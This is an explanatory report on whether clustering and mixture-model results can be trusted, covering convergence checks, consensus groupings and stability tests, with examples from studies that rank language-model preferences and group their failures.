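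Because the weights are known, the two solutions differ in substance, although the difference resembles label switching. One puts the larger group at 5 and the other puts it at −5. If 20 of the 30 points came from the larger group, the correct solution is about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as probable as the wrong one. Half of the chains still ended up in the wrong one, because where a chain ends up depends on where it started.

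The usual numerical check on several chains is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation inside them. As Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) define it in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*,

$$\hat{R}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac{1}{N}B}{W}}$$

where *N* is the number of draws per chain, *W* is the average variance within a chain, and *B* is *N* times the variance of the chain means. The current version first cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which also catches a chain that drifts. If all the chains explore the same region, R-hat is close to 1. Suppose instead that two long chains stay around 0 and two around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. R-hat is then about 5.4.

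Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains from widely spread starting points and using the results only if R-hat is below 1.01. Chains that had not converged sometimes passed the older threshold of 1.1. They also recommend an effective sample size above 400. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated draws. When chains are stuck in separate solutions, it is close to the number of solutions found, no matter how many draws are taken.

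If two chains find the same groups but number them differently, R-hat will be high for every component mean even though the chains agree. It therefore makes sense to relabel the groups first or to monitor a quantity that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the likelihood. The older R-hat formula could also miss real differences between chains. In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, it stayed near 1 when one of four chains had only a third of the variance of the others. They replaced it with a rank-based version that detects this.

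No version of R-hat can detect a solution that none of the chains visited. If each chain is equally likely to end in either of two solutions, all four chains in a run of four will end in the same solution about one time in eight, and R-hat will then look fine. Yao and colleagues accept that parallel runs can never rule out a missed solution. They suggest adding chains until the combined predictions stop improving, arguing that there is no need to find every solution that gives the same predictions.

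Repeated runs of a text model can reach different solutions. Yao and colleagues fitted a topic model, a mixture model in which each text can draw on several topics, to the 2,025 paragraphs of *Pride and Prejudice*. They compared the first paragraph's topic across the five runs given the most weight in their combined prediction. The topic's most typical words included "wickham" and "lydia" in one run, "bingley", "collins" and "darcy" in another, and "lady" and "catherine" in a third. People who named the topics from different runs would therefore describe the book differently.

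Finally, a model that is too simple can give one solution a very high probability when the data contain two groups. Yao and colleagues drew 100 points from two equally large groups, centred at 10 and −10, and fitted a model with only one centre. Nearly all of the posterior probability was near 10. They proved that even with unlimited data the posterior concentrates on one side, and that each side is equally likely, so a new sample could reverse the result.

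### When the behaviour itself is mixed

A similar mismatch can arise when researchers fit a single ranking to a language model's choices. These choices are often inconsistent, with the model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers usually treat this as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that the choices come from several rankings, each internally consistent.

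Here, a single solution contains several components, whereas in the rectangle, several alternative solutions describe the same data. An analyst can be unsure about the single solution in all the ways described above.

Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between two items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, with four wordings of the prompt, and labelled the items with random letters.

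The researchers first tested whether one noisy ranking could produce the choices. If it could, and the noise were independent, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. They averaged the shortfalls from this rule over all sets of three items and compared the result with 1,000 simulated data sets that followed one ranking. The real shortfall was too large for one ranking to explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, and it remained significant when they held the wording and order fixed.

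The effect varied widely in size, with a typical excess of 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The paper concludes that no single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices. This is slightly too strong, because the simulations only approximate the difference between two items' hidden scores, using the difference between their average win rates.

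Several consistent rankings can certainly produce cycles. If a model follows A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. In the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted, the model draws a ranking *k* for each answer, with probability *π*ₖ, and then picks item *i* over item *j* with probability

$$p_{ij}^{(k)} = \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})$$

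where *θ*ᵢₖ is the score of item *i* in ranking *k*, *σ* is a function that turns score differences into probabilities, and *α*ₖ is the share of answers that are coin flips. They allowed up to five rankings.

To count them, they used the exponential of the entropy of the weights. Two equally common rankings count as 2, and a 90–10 division counts as 1.38. These are the effective counts for five of the models, with an asterisk for poor convergence:

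| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The four marked fits had an R-hat above 1.01, an effective sample size below 100, or errors that the sampler reported. The minimum of 100 is much lower than the 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. The researchers also checked only the weights and the coin-flip shares, not the scores that define the rankings. They ran four chains per fit and aligned the components afterwards by Hungarian matching, because label switching was a serious problem.

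The highest counts are also the least certain. On synthetic data with one true ranking, the estimated scores correlated almost perfectly with the true ones. With five true rankings, the example fit in the paper still had a correlation of 0.95, but the rarer rankings were noticeably less accurate. The method failed to recover the rankings when many were similar or when coin flips dominated. Four of the fits to real data have an effective count above 4, which requires all five components. Five was the maximum, so a count of 4.89 may mean that more components were needed. The narrow intervals around the counts (4.86 to 4.91 for this one) don't include that uncertainty.

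The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choice in each. The mixture did as well as a single ranking or better in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives, which makes simple overfitting an unlikely explanation. The gains on jokes and cities were small or absent, even though OLMo 3 7B had an effective count of 4.86 rankings on cities. A high count therefore doesn't by itself show that the extra rankings are useful.

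Better prediction doesn't show that the model contains several value systems. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the model behaves *as if* it had several rankings. In their factual tasks, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Those rankings describe an inconsistent mistake about Denver rather than competing values. The same model's rankings on the moral dilemmas could have a similarly mundane origin.

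Other mechanisms can produce cycles. A model might compare an athlete with an executive by occupation and an executive with an old woman by age, applying one rule to different features. Errors might also be correlated across related comparisons, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such errors from a real mixture.

The mixture leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the effective count was 1.00, although the earlier test had rejected a single ranking for the same choices. Either the fitted mixture missed additional rankings in these cases or the cycles have another cause.

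The chains also all analysed the same answers, so their agreement can't show whether new answers would produce the same rankings. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for independent evidence in the models' written reasoning or their activations. For example, if a model used a recognisable line of reasoning whenever it followed a ranking that favours protecting children, the case for a distinct value system would be much stronger.

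## How are many runs combined into one grouping, and what does that hide?

When runs disagree, researchers usually still want one grouping to report. They can pick a single run or combine all the runs into a consensus. Either way, a reader who sees only the final grouping can't tell whether all the runs agreed or only a narrow majority did.

### The co-clustering matrix

Suppose three runs sort five language models, A to E, into families. Two runs give AB|CDE and one gives ABC|DE. The co-clustering matrix lists the share of runs that put each pair together:

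| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| **E** | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

Every fraction is in C's row or column, so C is the only model that moved.

Consensus clustering combines several groupings into one. In a common version, each run clusters a random subset of the objects. The analyst then builds a matrix whose entry for each pair of objects is the number of runs that put the two together divided by the number that included both. Finally, the analyst clusters the objects using 1 minus each entry as the distance between that pair.

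Averaging over runs loses information about which pairs of objects are grouped in the same run. If one run gives AB|CD and another leaves all four objects on their own, A and B share a group in half of the runs, and so do C and D. Two runs that give AB|C|D and A|B|CD produce the same matrix of pair frequencies, although the pairs AB and CD never occur in the same run.

### Choosing the closest grouping

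Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, regard clustering the matrix as ad hoc. They prefer to define a loss, which measures how far one grouping is from another, and to report the grouping with the smallest average loss.

Binder's loss counts the pairs that one grouping puts together and the other keeps apart. To minimise its average over the runs, the analyst can look for the grouping that minimises

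$$\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]-p_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the matrix entry for objects *i* and *j*, and the first term is 1 if the grouping puts them together and 0 if it doesn't. For AB|CDE, four pairs (AC, BC, CD and CE) are each off by 1/3, so the loss is 4 × 1/9 = 4/9. For ABC|DE, the same four pairs are each off by 2/3, so the loss is 4 × 4/9 = 16/9. Absolute differences give 4/3 and 8/3, which are the average numbers of pairs on which each grouping disagrees with a run. Squaring lowers the loss of every possible grouping by the same amount (8/9 here), so both versions have the same winner.

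AB|CDE has the lowest possible loss because it rounds every entry of the matrix to the nearest whole number. But three runs that all produced AB|CDE would have the same summary, so the summary doesn't show that C changed groups between runs. Reporting the loss as well would reveal that the runs disagreed, since unanimous runs have a loss of 0, but only the matrix shows that they disagreed about C.

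The consensus can be a grouping that no run produced. Suppose three runs sort nine objects into three groups and return BC|ADEF|GHI, ABC|EF|DGHI and ABCG|DEF|HI. Two of the three runs put A with B and C, two put D with E and F, and two put G with H and I, so the consensus is ABC|DEF|GHI. This is useful if the differences between runs are random errors. In nearly all of their examples, Wade and Ghahramani found a summary with a lower expected loss than any grouping their sampler had visited.

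Wade and Ghahramani recommend a different loss, the variation of information:

$$\text{VI}(c,c') = H(c)+H(c')-2I(c,c')$$

*H* is the entropy of a grouping, the uncertainty in bits about which group a randomly chosen object belongs to. *I* is the mutual information, the amount by which that uncertainty falls once the object's group in the other grouping is known. Identical groupings are 0 bits apart, and the maximum distance for *n* objects is log₂ *n*. AB|CDE and ABC|DE are 1.10 bits apart, out of a maximum of 2.32. AB|CDE is still the winner, with an average distance to the three runs of 0.37 bits, compared with 0.73 for ABC|DE.

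On larger data sets, the choice of loss can affect how many groups the summary has. For example, if 100 objects belong to two groups of 50, putting them all in one group gets 2,500 pairs wrong, while putting each in its own group gets 2,450 wrong. Binder's loss is therefore slightly lower for 100 groups than for one. The variation of information is 1 bit for the single group and 5.64 bits for the 100 groups, so by this measure the single group is better. Wade and Ghahramani find this second ranking much more sensible. A summary with many tiny groups may therefore partly result from Binder's loss favouring splits.

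### Why the best consensus is hard to find

Rounding each entry worked for the five models, but it can give contradictory results. Suppose three runs give ABC, AB|C and A|BC. Most runs put A with B, and most put B with C, but most keep A and C apart. No grouping can match all three majorities. The three runs' groupings tie for the smallest squared loss, 2/3, so a program that returns only one of them makes an arbitrary choice.

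Because pairs can't be decided one at a time, the search has to compare whole groupings. There are 52 ways to group five objects, 115,975 ways to group ten and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ ways to group 25. Finding the consensus that disagrees with the runs on the fewest pairs is NP-complete even for three runs, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Wade and Ghahramani note that a sampler often visits no grouping more than once, so choosing the most frequent grouping isn't a reliable alternative.

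They use a greedy search instead. It starts from some grouping, compares nearby groupings that split one group or merge two, moves to the one with the lowest expected loss, and stops when no move helps. This combining step can get stuck in a local optimum, just as k-means can. Its result depends on the starting point and on how many neighbours the search examines, so they recommend several restarts. To save time, they also replace the expected variation of information with a lower bound computed from the co-clustering matrix alone.

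A simpler option is to choose one of the groupings that the sampler visited. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Spatio-Temporal Dirichlet Process Mixture Model on Linear Networks for Crime Data*, did this for 1,423 robberies in Valencia. From 20,000 MCMC iterations, they selected the one whose grouping was closest to the co-clustering matrix under squared Binder loss. This avoids label switching, but it also removes real variability, such as a robbery whose assignment moves between two hotspots.

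### Credible balls

Wade and Ghahramani's alternative is to report a set of plausible groupings along with the summary. Their credible ball around a summary *c*\* is

$$B_{\epsilon}(c^*)=\{c : d(c^*,c)\le \epsilon\}$$

where *d* is the distance between two groupings, measured by the variation of information or Binder's loss. The radius *ε* is the smallest one for which the ball contains at least 95% of the posterior probability. To find it, the analyst measures the distance from every draw to the summary and widens the ball until it holds 95% of the draws.

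The ball usually contains far too many groupings to list, so Wade and Ghahramani report its extremes. These are the grouping farthest from the summary overall, the farthest among those with the fewest clusters, and the farthest among those with the most clusters. For the five models, the distances from AB|CDE to the three runs are 0, 0 and 1.10 bits. A 95% ball has to include all three runs, so its radius is 1.10 and every extreme is ABC|DE. Comparing this with AB|CDE shows that C moved. A 50% ball would have a radius of 0 and contain only AB|CDE.

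Wade and Ghahramani found that a heat map of the co-clustering matrix, the usual way to show uncertainty, understates it compared with the 95% ball. The ball has limits of its own:

- The 95% is a probability only if the groupings are draws from a posterior distribution that the sampler has explored properly. A ball around k-means runs only shows where the algorithm tends to end up.
- Even with proper draws, the ball may miss the true grouping more than 5% of the time. *Discussion on Bayesian Cluster Analysis* (2018) raises this as a question about the method. A model that assumes the wrong cluster shape could give a small ball in the wrong place.
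- A ball has only one centre. If half of the draws support one grouping and half support a very different one, the ball has to stretch from one to the other, and it takes in groupings that hardly any draw supports.

### Clustering the parameters

Sometimes researchers care more about what each group is like than about who belongs to it. CliPS (short for "clustering in the parameter space") is a method for this. Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün (2026), in *CliPS*, cluster the parameters that the sampler has drawn:

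1. Fit a mixture model by MCMC and count, in each draw, the components that have at least one member.
2. Keep only the draws with the most common count, K.
3. Pool the parameters of all the components in these draws (their means, for example) and sort them into K groups with k-means.
4. Check each draw. If its K components fall into K different groups, use those groups as the labels. If not, discard the draw.

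With four components, a draw whose components fall into groups 1, 3, 4 and 2 passes, but a draw with groups 2, 1, 2 and 3 fails because two components are in group 2. Many relabelling methods force a one-to-one match on every draw. CliPS doesn't, so a high share of failed draws is a warning that the clusters overlap. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues call this share the non-permutation rate. If it stays high whatever the analyst tries, they advise questioning whether the data have a usable cluster structure.

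A low rate can be misleading because it covers only the draws kept in step 2. In a study of 93 children's reactions to unfamiliar situations, two clusters were the most common result, and none of the two-cluster draws failed the check. But only 978 of the 2,000 draws had two clusters. CliPS had already discarded the other 1,022, which had more than two.

For the wage histories of 1,000 Austrian workers, nine clusters were the most common result, but in most of those draws one cluster contained only one or two workers. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues wanted a few large groups, so they chose eight clusters, which also lowered the failure rate from 8% to 1.4%. Their final description uses 1,328 of 9,000 draws (15%). Choosing eight clusters makes sense for studying general patterns of wage mobility, but it would be a bad choice for someone looking for rare behaviour.

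Wade (2026), in *Comments on: 'CliPS'*, reran an example with 145 patients, some of whom had diabetes. The original analysis had found three clusters. Because of technical trouble with the original model, Wade used a slightly different version, and four became the most common number of clusters. Wade then summarised the new draws in several ways. One replaced k-means with DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm like HDBSCAN, so it could use draws with any number of clusters. Another was WASABI, Balocchi and Wade's method, which reports a few weighted groupings.

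| Summary of the same 1,000 draws | Result |
|---|---|
| CliPS | Four clusters, based on 518 draws |
| CliPS with DBSCAN | Three clusters in almost every draw and a fourth in fewer than half, based on 999 draws |
| Variation of information with a 95% ball | Three clusters; the groupings in the ball have three to five |
| WASABI | Three clusters (weight 0.605) or four (weight 0.395) |

All four summaries agree on three main groups. Plain CliPS presents the small fourth group as if it were as certain as the others, but the other three summaries show that its existence is in doubt.

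CliPS did much worse when Wade tried it on 600 simulated points from four overlapping clusters. The draws most often had six clusters, and 96% of those six-cluster draws failed the check, which left only 93 of the 10,000 draws. The high failure rate was a clear warning, as intended. WASABI gave a weight of 0.65 to a grouping with one cluster and 0.35 to a grouping with three, so it showed the uncertainty but didn't recover the true four clusters either.

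Wade also asks what the surviving draws represent. After step 2, the draws approximate the posterior distribution for a given number of clusters. Step 4 then removes those in which clusters were hard to tell apart, and it isn't clear what distribution remains. This removal may make the clusters look better separated than they are.

### The order of the steps

Many analyses both relabel the draws and summarise them as one grouping, and the order can change the result. Clarke and Fop (2025), in *A Latent Position Co-Clustering Model for Multiplex Networks*, cluster several networks that connect the same people, and also cluster the people within each group of networks. They first find a summary with Wade and Ghahramani's method, then relabel the draws with a check like the one in CliPS, using the summary's number of clusters as K. They say that reversing the order "can yield different results",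 but their main text doesn't say how different.

In Wade's rerun, summarising first gives three clusters. The 553 draws with four clusters can't be matched one-to-one with those three, so at most 447 draws remain. Relabelling first, as CliPS does, gives four clusters and keeps 518 of those 553 draws, so the two orders keep none of the same draws.

Clarke and Fop also found that a group disappeared during relabelling in the Facebook network of a Danish computer science department. Their summary separated people with connections from people without any, but relabelling merged the two groups. Clarke and Fop kept the separation because the unconnected people probably had no Facebook account.

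Discarding whole runs before measuring agreement has a similar effect. For 21 networks of who asks whom for advice at a company, Clarke and Fop ran 40 chains and found three clusters of networks in 34 of them. They left out the other six and reported an ARI of 1, which means perfect agreement, among the 34. But two chains picked at random from all 40 would both be among those 34 only 72% of the time. For the Danish department, they excluded two of the 40 chains because one of the groupings was hard to interpret. Since they selected chains partly for interpretability, the agreement among the remaining chains is weaker evidence that the method reliably finds interpretable groups.

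### Informal clean-up

Researchers often tidy their groups without a formal method, and the effect on stability depends on what they change.

**Forcing outliers into clusters** can remove some noise. An answer near HDBSCAN's density threshold may be an outlier in one run and a cluster member in the next, and assigning it to the nearest cluster gives it a stable label if one cluster is clearly nearest. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, clustered 14,648 papers about the limitations of language models and reassigned outliers because many were close in meaning to an existing topic. They still list 13.1% of the papers in one collection and 14.1% in the other as outliers, which is more informative than forcing every paper into a topic. An answer halfway between two clusters can still switch between runs after reassignment, but it now looks like an ordinary member of whichever cluster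 it is in. Reassignment also hides failures too rare to form their own cluster, because it places them in clusters of more common ones.

**Merging small clusters** helps when they are pieces of one real group. When K is too large and k-means splits a different real cluster in each run, rejoining the halves gives the same clusters in every run. Merging by size alone is riskier. Suppose one run finds a cluster of 20 dangerous answers, and another run splits them into groups of 12 and 8. If the analyst moves every cluster with fewer than 25 members into "other", the two runs agree perfectly, but the dangerous answers are missing from both reports.

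**Mapping answers by hand to standard outcomes** removes differences in wording. "I can't help with that" and "I won't answer this" can both count as refusals, and swapping one for the other in a rerun isn't an important change. But suppose a chatbot gives 30 flat refusals and 10 partial answers in one run, and 20 of each in the next. If the analyst counts partial answers as refusals, both runs have 40 refusals, and the counts don't show the increase in partial answers.

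The mapping can also vary from person to person. Kostikova and colleagues had two experts assign papers to topics from a fixed list. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was 0.79 for one collection of papers and 0.71 for the other. If only one person does the mapping, this variation is hidden.

Matching whole groups by hand can make agreement look stronger than it is. Kostikova and colleagues compared HDBSCAN with a second method, in which a language model assigns the topics, and checked whether matched topics grew or shrank in the same way over time. In the larger collection, six of eight topics trended in the same direction. However, the researchers matched one of the six, "knowledge editing", by name because the two methods assigned largely different papers to it. Its shared trend is therefore weak evidence that both methods found the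 same group.

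## Does a repeatable clustering show that the clusters are real?

Repeated runs can produce identical clusters that don't exist outside the analysis. Repeatability is still some evidence, and analysts rely on it most when choosing K, the number of clusters.

### Choosing K by stability

Without true labels, there is no known answer to check the number of clusters, K, against. Stability seems to offer another way to check it, because an analysis that finds real clusters should find them again in new data. In von Luxburg's example, four clusters sit at the corners of a square, and only K = 4 gives the same answer every time. K = 2 allows two equally good splits, and K = 5 has to divide one of the four clusters, but which one it divides can vary.

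Written out, von Luxburg's measure of instability is

$$\text{Instab}(K,n) = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(C_K(S_n),\,C_K(S'_n)\big)\right]$$

where *S*ₙ and *S*′ₙ are two samples of *n* points, *C*_K is the clustering, and *d* is the share of points whose cluster differs after the best matching of labels. In practice, analysts cluster altered copies of a single sample at each value of K, average the distances between the results, and choose the K with the lowest average.

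### Stable with the wrong K

Suppose the data form three tight clusters of equal size on a line, at 0, 2 and 10, and the analyst sets K = 2. Merging the first two clusters gives an average squared distance to the cluster centre of 0.67, and merging the last two gives 10.67. A k-means that always finds the best solution will merge the first two every time, so its instability is zero even though K is wrong.

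If the middle cluster is at 5 instead, both mergers have the same objective value, 4.17, and chance differences between samples decide which one occurs. Two samples lead to different mergers half of the time, and a third of the points then change cluster, so the instability is 1/6. K = 2 is equally wrong in both cases, but instability reveals this only in the second.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, showed that this holds in general. With enough data, an idealised k-means is stable if its objective has a single best solution and unstable if it has several, for instance because the data are symmetric. *Stability of K-Means Clustering* later completed the result for data that can take only finitely many values. Neither theorem depends on whether K is correct.

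Symmetry can also make the right K unstable. Most people would see two rings, one inside the other, as two clusters. But k-means always separates two clusters with a straight line, so it cuts across the rings, and any rotation of the cut is just as good. If the cuts pass through the centre, two cuts in random directions disagree on 25% of the points on average.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example, with about 90% of the data in one group and 10% in another, where clustering is unstable with two centres and stable with three. One way to build such a case is to spread 90% of the data evenly between 0 and 10 and put the rest at 16.56. With K = 2, separating the groups gives a mean squared distance to the nearest centre of 7.5. Cutting the large group at about 7.3 and joining the right-hand piece to the small group gives the same value. With K = 3 there is no such tie,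 because the best solution always separates the groups and halves the large one.

Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so the theorem seems to imply that every K is stable once the sample is large. Von Luxburg considers this an artefact of assuming that the algorithm always finds the best solution. In practice, k-means can also end at different local optima on different runs, which tends to make it unstable when K is too large. A K that is too small can still be stable, so stability is weaker evidence for a K than instability is against it.

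A stable boundary need not run through a gap in the data either. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) constructed stable clusterings whose boundaries run through dense regions. They proved that instability is limited by how much data lies close to the cluster boundaries, so a highly unstable clustering must have a lot of data there, but a stable one may too. They also argue that without strong assumptions about the data, no guarantee can connect the stability measured on a finite sample to the true stability.

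Mourer and colleagues propose a second requirement in addition to stability, that no cluster should itself contain a stable clustering. In their example with three clusters, dividing the data into K = 1, 2 or 3 clusters was perfectly stable under moderate noise, but with K = 1 or 2 some clusters could be stably divided further. Their score subtracts the stability found within clusters from the stability of the whole clustering.

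On 73 artificial data sets, one version of this score found the true K for k-means 56 times. Two older stability methods found it 20 and 45 times, and choosing the K with the best silhouette score found it 46 times. The true K isn't always the best choice. On one data set with four clusters, k-means agreed much better with the true groups at K = 3 (an ARI of 0.92) than at K = 4 (0.58), because at K = 4 it split the largest cluster and left two small ones merged. Mourer and colleagues also had trouble finding real data to test on, because the original measurements seldom formed clusters and the known categories did not always match a natural division. They had to transform most of the data first.

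### When the true topics are known

Researchers can measure stability and recovery side by side in simulated data. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) measured both for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model in which each topic is a list of word probabilities.

They made up ten topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words and used them to generate 50 collections of 1,000 documents each. They fitted LDA to each collection 50 times with different seeds. They repeated this for five kinds of topics, from ones with no words in common to ones that overlapped heavily.

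After matching the topics, they compared them in three ways:

- **Jensen–Shannon similarity** compares the probabilities of all the words.
- **Jaccard similarity** compares the ten most probable words, ignoring their order. Two lists that share eight words score 8/12, or 0.67.
- **Rank-biased overlap** compares the same ten words but gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list.

For each measure they calculated the mean similarity *m* and its variance *v*, and defined instability as

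$$\sqrt{(1-m)^2 + v^2}$$

averaged over the collections. The variance has little influence on this score. With a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01, for instance, the instability is 0.2002, barely more than 1 minus the mean.

For all five kinds of topics, the full word probabilities of refitted topics resembled each other more than they resembled those of the true topics. Comparing only the top ten words mostly gave the same result. The one clear exception was topics with no words in common, where the fitted lists matched the true ones at least as well as they matched each other. This exception is hard to interpret because 100 words had exactly the same probability in each of those true topics, so their true top ten is not well defined.

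Refits can share an error because they all use the same documents. If a word appears too often in one collection by chance, every fit to that collection will probably overestimate its frequency, and changing the seed won't reveal the mistake. Some error is therefore unavoidable with a limited number of documents, but it doesn't mean that the topics were about the wrong subjects.

Stability did give some information about the number of topics. Magsarjav and colleagues tried every value from 5 to 20, and instability on the full probabilities dipped at the true value of 10 for all but the most heavily overlapping topics. When they used Jaccard similarity, instability levelled off at around 10 topics for the same four kinds, and the change was sharpest for topics with no words in common. So an analyst could have found roughly the right number of topics but got the topics partly wrong.

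The three measures did not always give the same best K. On 20 Newsgroups, a real collection of over 18,000 posts in 20 labelled categories, the top words were most repeatable at around K = 20, but the full probabilities were most repeatable at K = 13, the smallest value tried. The 20 categories are only a reference point, since one newsgroup can cover several topics.

### Agreement that comes from the starting point

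Runs may also agree because they all begin from the same starting points. *A Geometric Analysis of Initialization Bias in Spherical K-Means* (Balanov and Bendory, 2026) studies a version of k-means that compares objects by the angle between them, as analysts often do with embeddings. Balanov and Bendory apply it to data with no clusters, where every direction is equally likely. As in ordinary k-means, each starting direction moves to the average of the points nearest to it.

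Suppose the data lie evenly around a circle, and the two starting directions are east and north. The first update turns them to south-east and north-west. These are opposite, so with unlimited data they never move again. The algorithm returns two clusters, with a border running from south-west to north-east.

An analyst who keeps this start and draws a new large sample will get almost the same border after the first few rounds. The measured instability is then close to zero, although the only thing the runs share is the analyst's choice of start. With random starts, the border would point in a different direction each time, and two runs would disagree on 25% of the points on average. (In a long run on a finite sample, irregularities in the data can slowly turn the border, so the false agreement is strongest when the algorithm stops early.)

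More clusters can make the effect stronger. As K grows, each starting direction has a smaller region around it, and the average of that region lies closer to the start. Balanov and Bendory show that after one update from random starts, the average squared angle between old and new directions shrinks at least as fast as

$$K^{-2/(d-1)}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions. On an ordinary sphere, doubling K halves this bound. With 100 dimensions, doubling K lowers it by only 1.4%, so the formula has little to offer for typical text embeddings. They have a separate result for high dimensions, in which the updated directions also approach their starting values, but it requires starting directions that are nearly at right angles and symmetrically arranged.

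Further rounds may remove the bias only slowly. On the circle, the directions gradually become evenly spaced. With 20 directions, the most persistent part of the original uneven spacing takes about 28 rounds to halve, and with 100 it takes about 700. The bias also remains when the data contain real but very spread-out clusters, because the first update is still close to what it would be with no clusters.

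*Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models* (Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel, 2024) illustrates the problem by clustering images of pure noise, with portraits of 12 mathematicians as the starting centres. Averages of noise should tend towards a blank image, but after one round of k-means or EM, the estimated centres were biased towards the portraits.

The same risk arises when a fixed random seed gives every run the same starting centres, or when every run starts from an existing taxonomy or from the centres of an earlier run. Fixing the start makes a result reproducible but removes one of the differences that a stability test should measure.

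### Comparing with data that have no clusters

Agreement and separation can both arise without clusters, so it helps to know how much of each to expect from data that have none. In a null comparison, the analyst estimates this by generating data without the structure in question and analysing them in the same way as the real data, then checks whether the real data score better.

Choosing K by stability needs such a baseline because instability tends to rise with K even when there are no clusters. In a common correction described by von Luxburg, the analyst shuffles each variable separately across the objects, measures the instability of the shuffled data, and divides the real data's instability by it. Von Luxburg says that the correction often makes no difference in von Luxburg's own experience, and that nobody has compared the available corrections thoroughly.

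The baseline also determines what a positive result means. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (Masoero, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that compares the distances between nearest neighbours in the real data with those in data simulated from a baseline such as a single bell-shaped distribution. If the real distances are very unusual compared with the simulated ones, the analyst rejects the idea that the data form one such group. But the test can also reject points spread evenly over a square, because they aren't bell-shaped, even though they contain no clusters.

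*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) uses a null comparison to defend a taxonomy of language-model failures. Saban gave 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks to 18 models and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models failed. He grouped the tasks mainly by which models passed and failed them, with a small weight for the meaning of the text. To do this, he compressed the information to 30 dimensions and applied HDBSCAN, which produced 25 clusters with a low silhouette score of 0.119.

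To show that this score was more than chance, Saban shuffled each model's results across the tasks 1,000 times. This keeps every model's pass rate but destroys any tendency of models to fail the same tasks. The shuffled data had an average silhouette of −0.085, and none of the 1,000 shuffles matched the real data. (The real data scored 0.140 here, because the test used a rerun that had found 23 clusters instead of 25.)

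The difference is large, but the comparison isn't fair. Saban clustered only the real data and kept those labels for every shuffle. A clustering algorithm fits its labels to the data it is given, so they will nearly always fit shuffled data less well. For example, 1,000 points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, but k-means with K = 2 splits the line in the middle and gives an average silhouette of 0.63. Shuffling the positions but keeping the labels lowers the silhouette to about 0 every time, so the test finds two "significant" clusters. Clustering each shuffled data set again would give 0.63 each time and correctly show no difference.

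Saban kept the labels fixed because clustering 1,000 times would have taken too much computation, and expected the same conclusion either way. The test therefore shows that the labels are related to the pattern of failures, but not that the real data cluster better than shuffled data would.

Even a fair version would leave other explanations open. If some tasks are harder than others, models will tend to fail the same ones, and shuffling destroys that pattern too. A smooth scale from easy to hard could therefore beat the null without any separate kinds of failure. Missing data could also contribute. Twelve of the models had no results for three benchmarks that supplied half of the 1,253 tasks, and Saban filled these gaps with each model's average. This makes the affected tasks look alike, and shuffling breaks up that similarity as well. Other ways of handling the gaps gave between 10 and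 14 clusters, so the data don't clearly support 25 clusters.

Saban also resampled the tasks 50 times and found an average ARI of 0.99. But the embedding stayed the same, and a single seed controlled every random step. The test therefore leaves out part of the variation, and the change from 25 clusters to 23 suggests that the omitted part matters.

### Groupings for a purpose

Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that most data sets have no unique true clustering, because the same objects belong to real categories in many ways. Men and women, for example, may not differ in their answers to an attitude survey, so an algorithm that finds other groups in the answers hasn't made a mistake. Failures of a language model could likewise be usefully grouped by cause, by subject or by the harm they do.

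Hennig distinguishes two aims of clustering. Researchers with a realist aim want to discover a structure that exists independently of their analysis. Those with a constructive aim divide the data for a practical reason, such as summarising it, whether or not the groups differ in any deeper way. Hennig says researchers still have to state their purpose and what should make objects belong together, and choose a method to match. K-means is a poor choice for biological species, for instance, because it penalises large differences within a cluster and some species vary widely.

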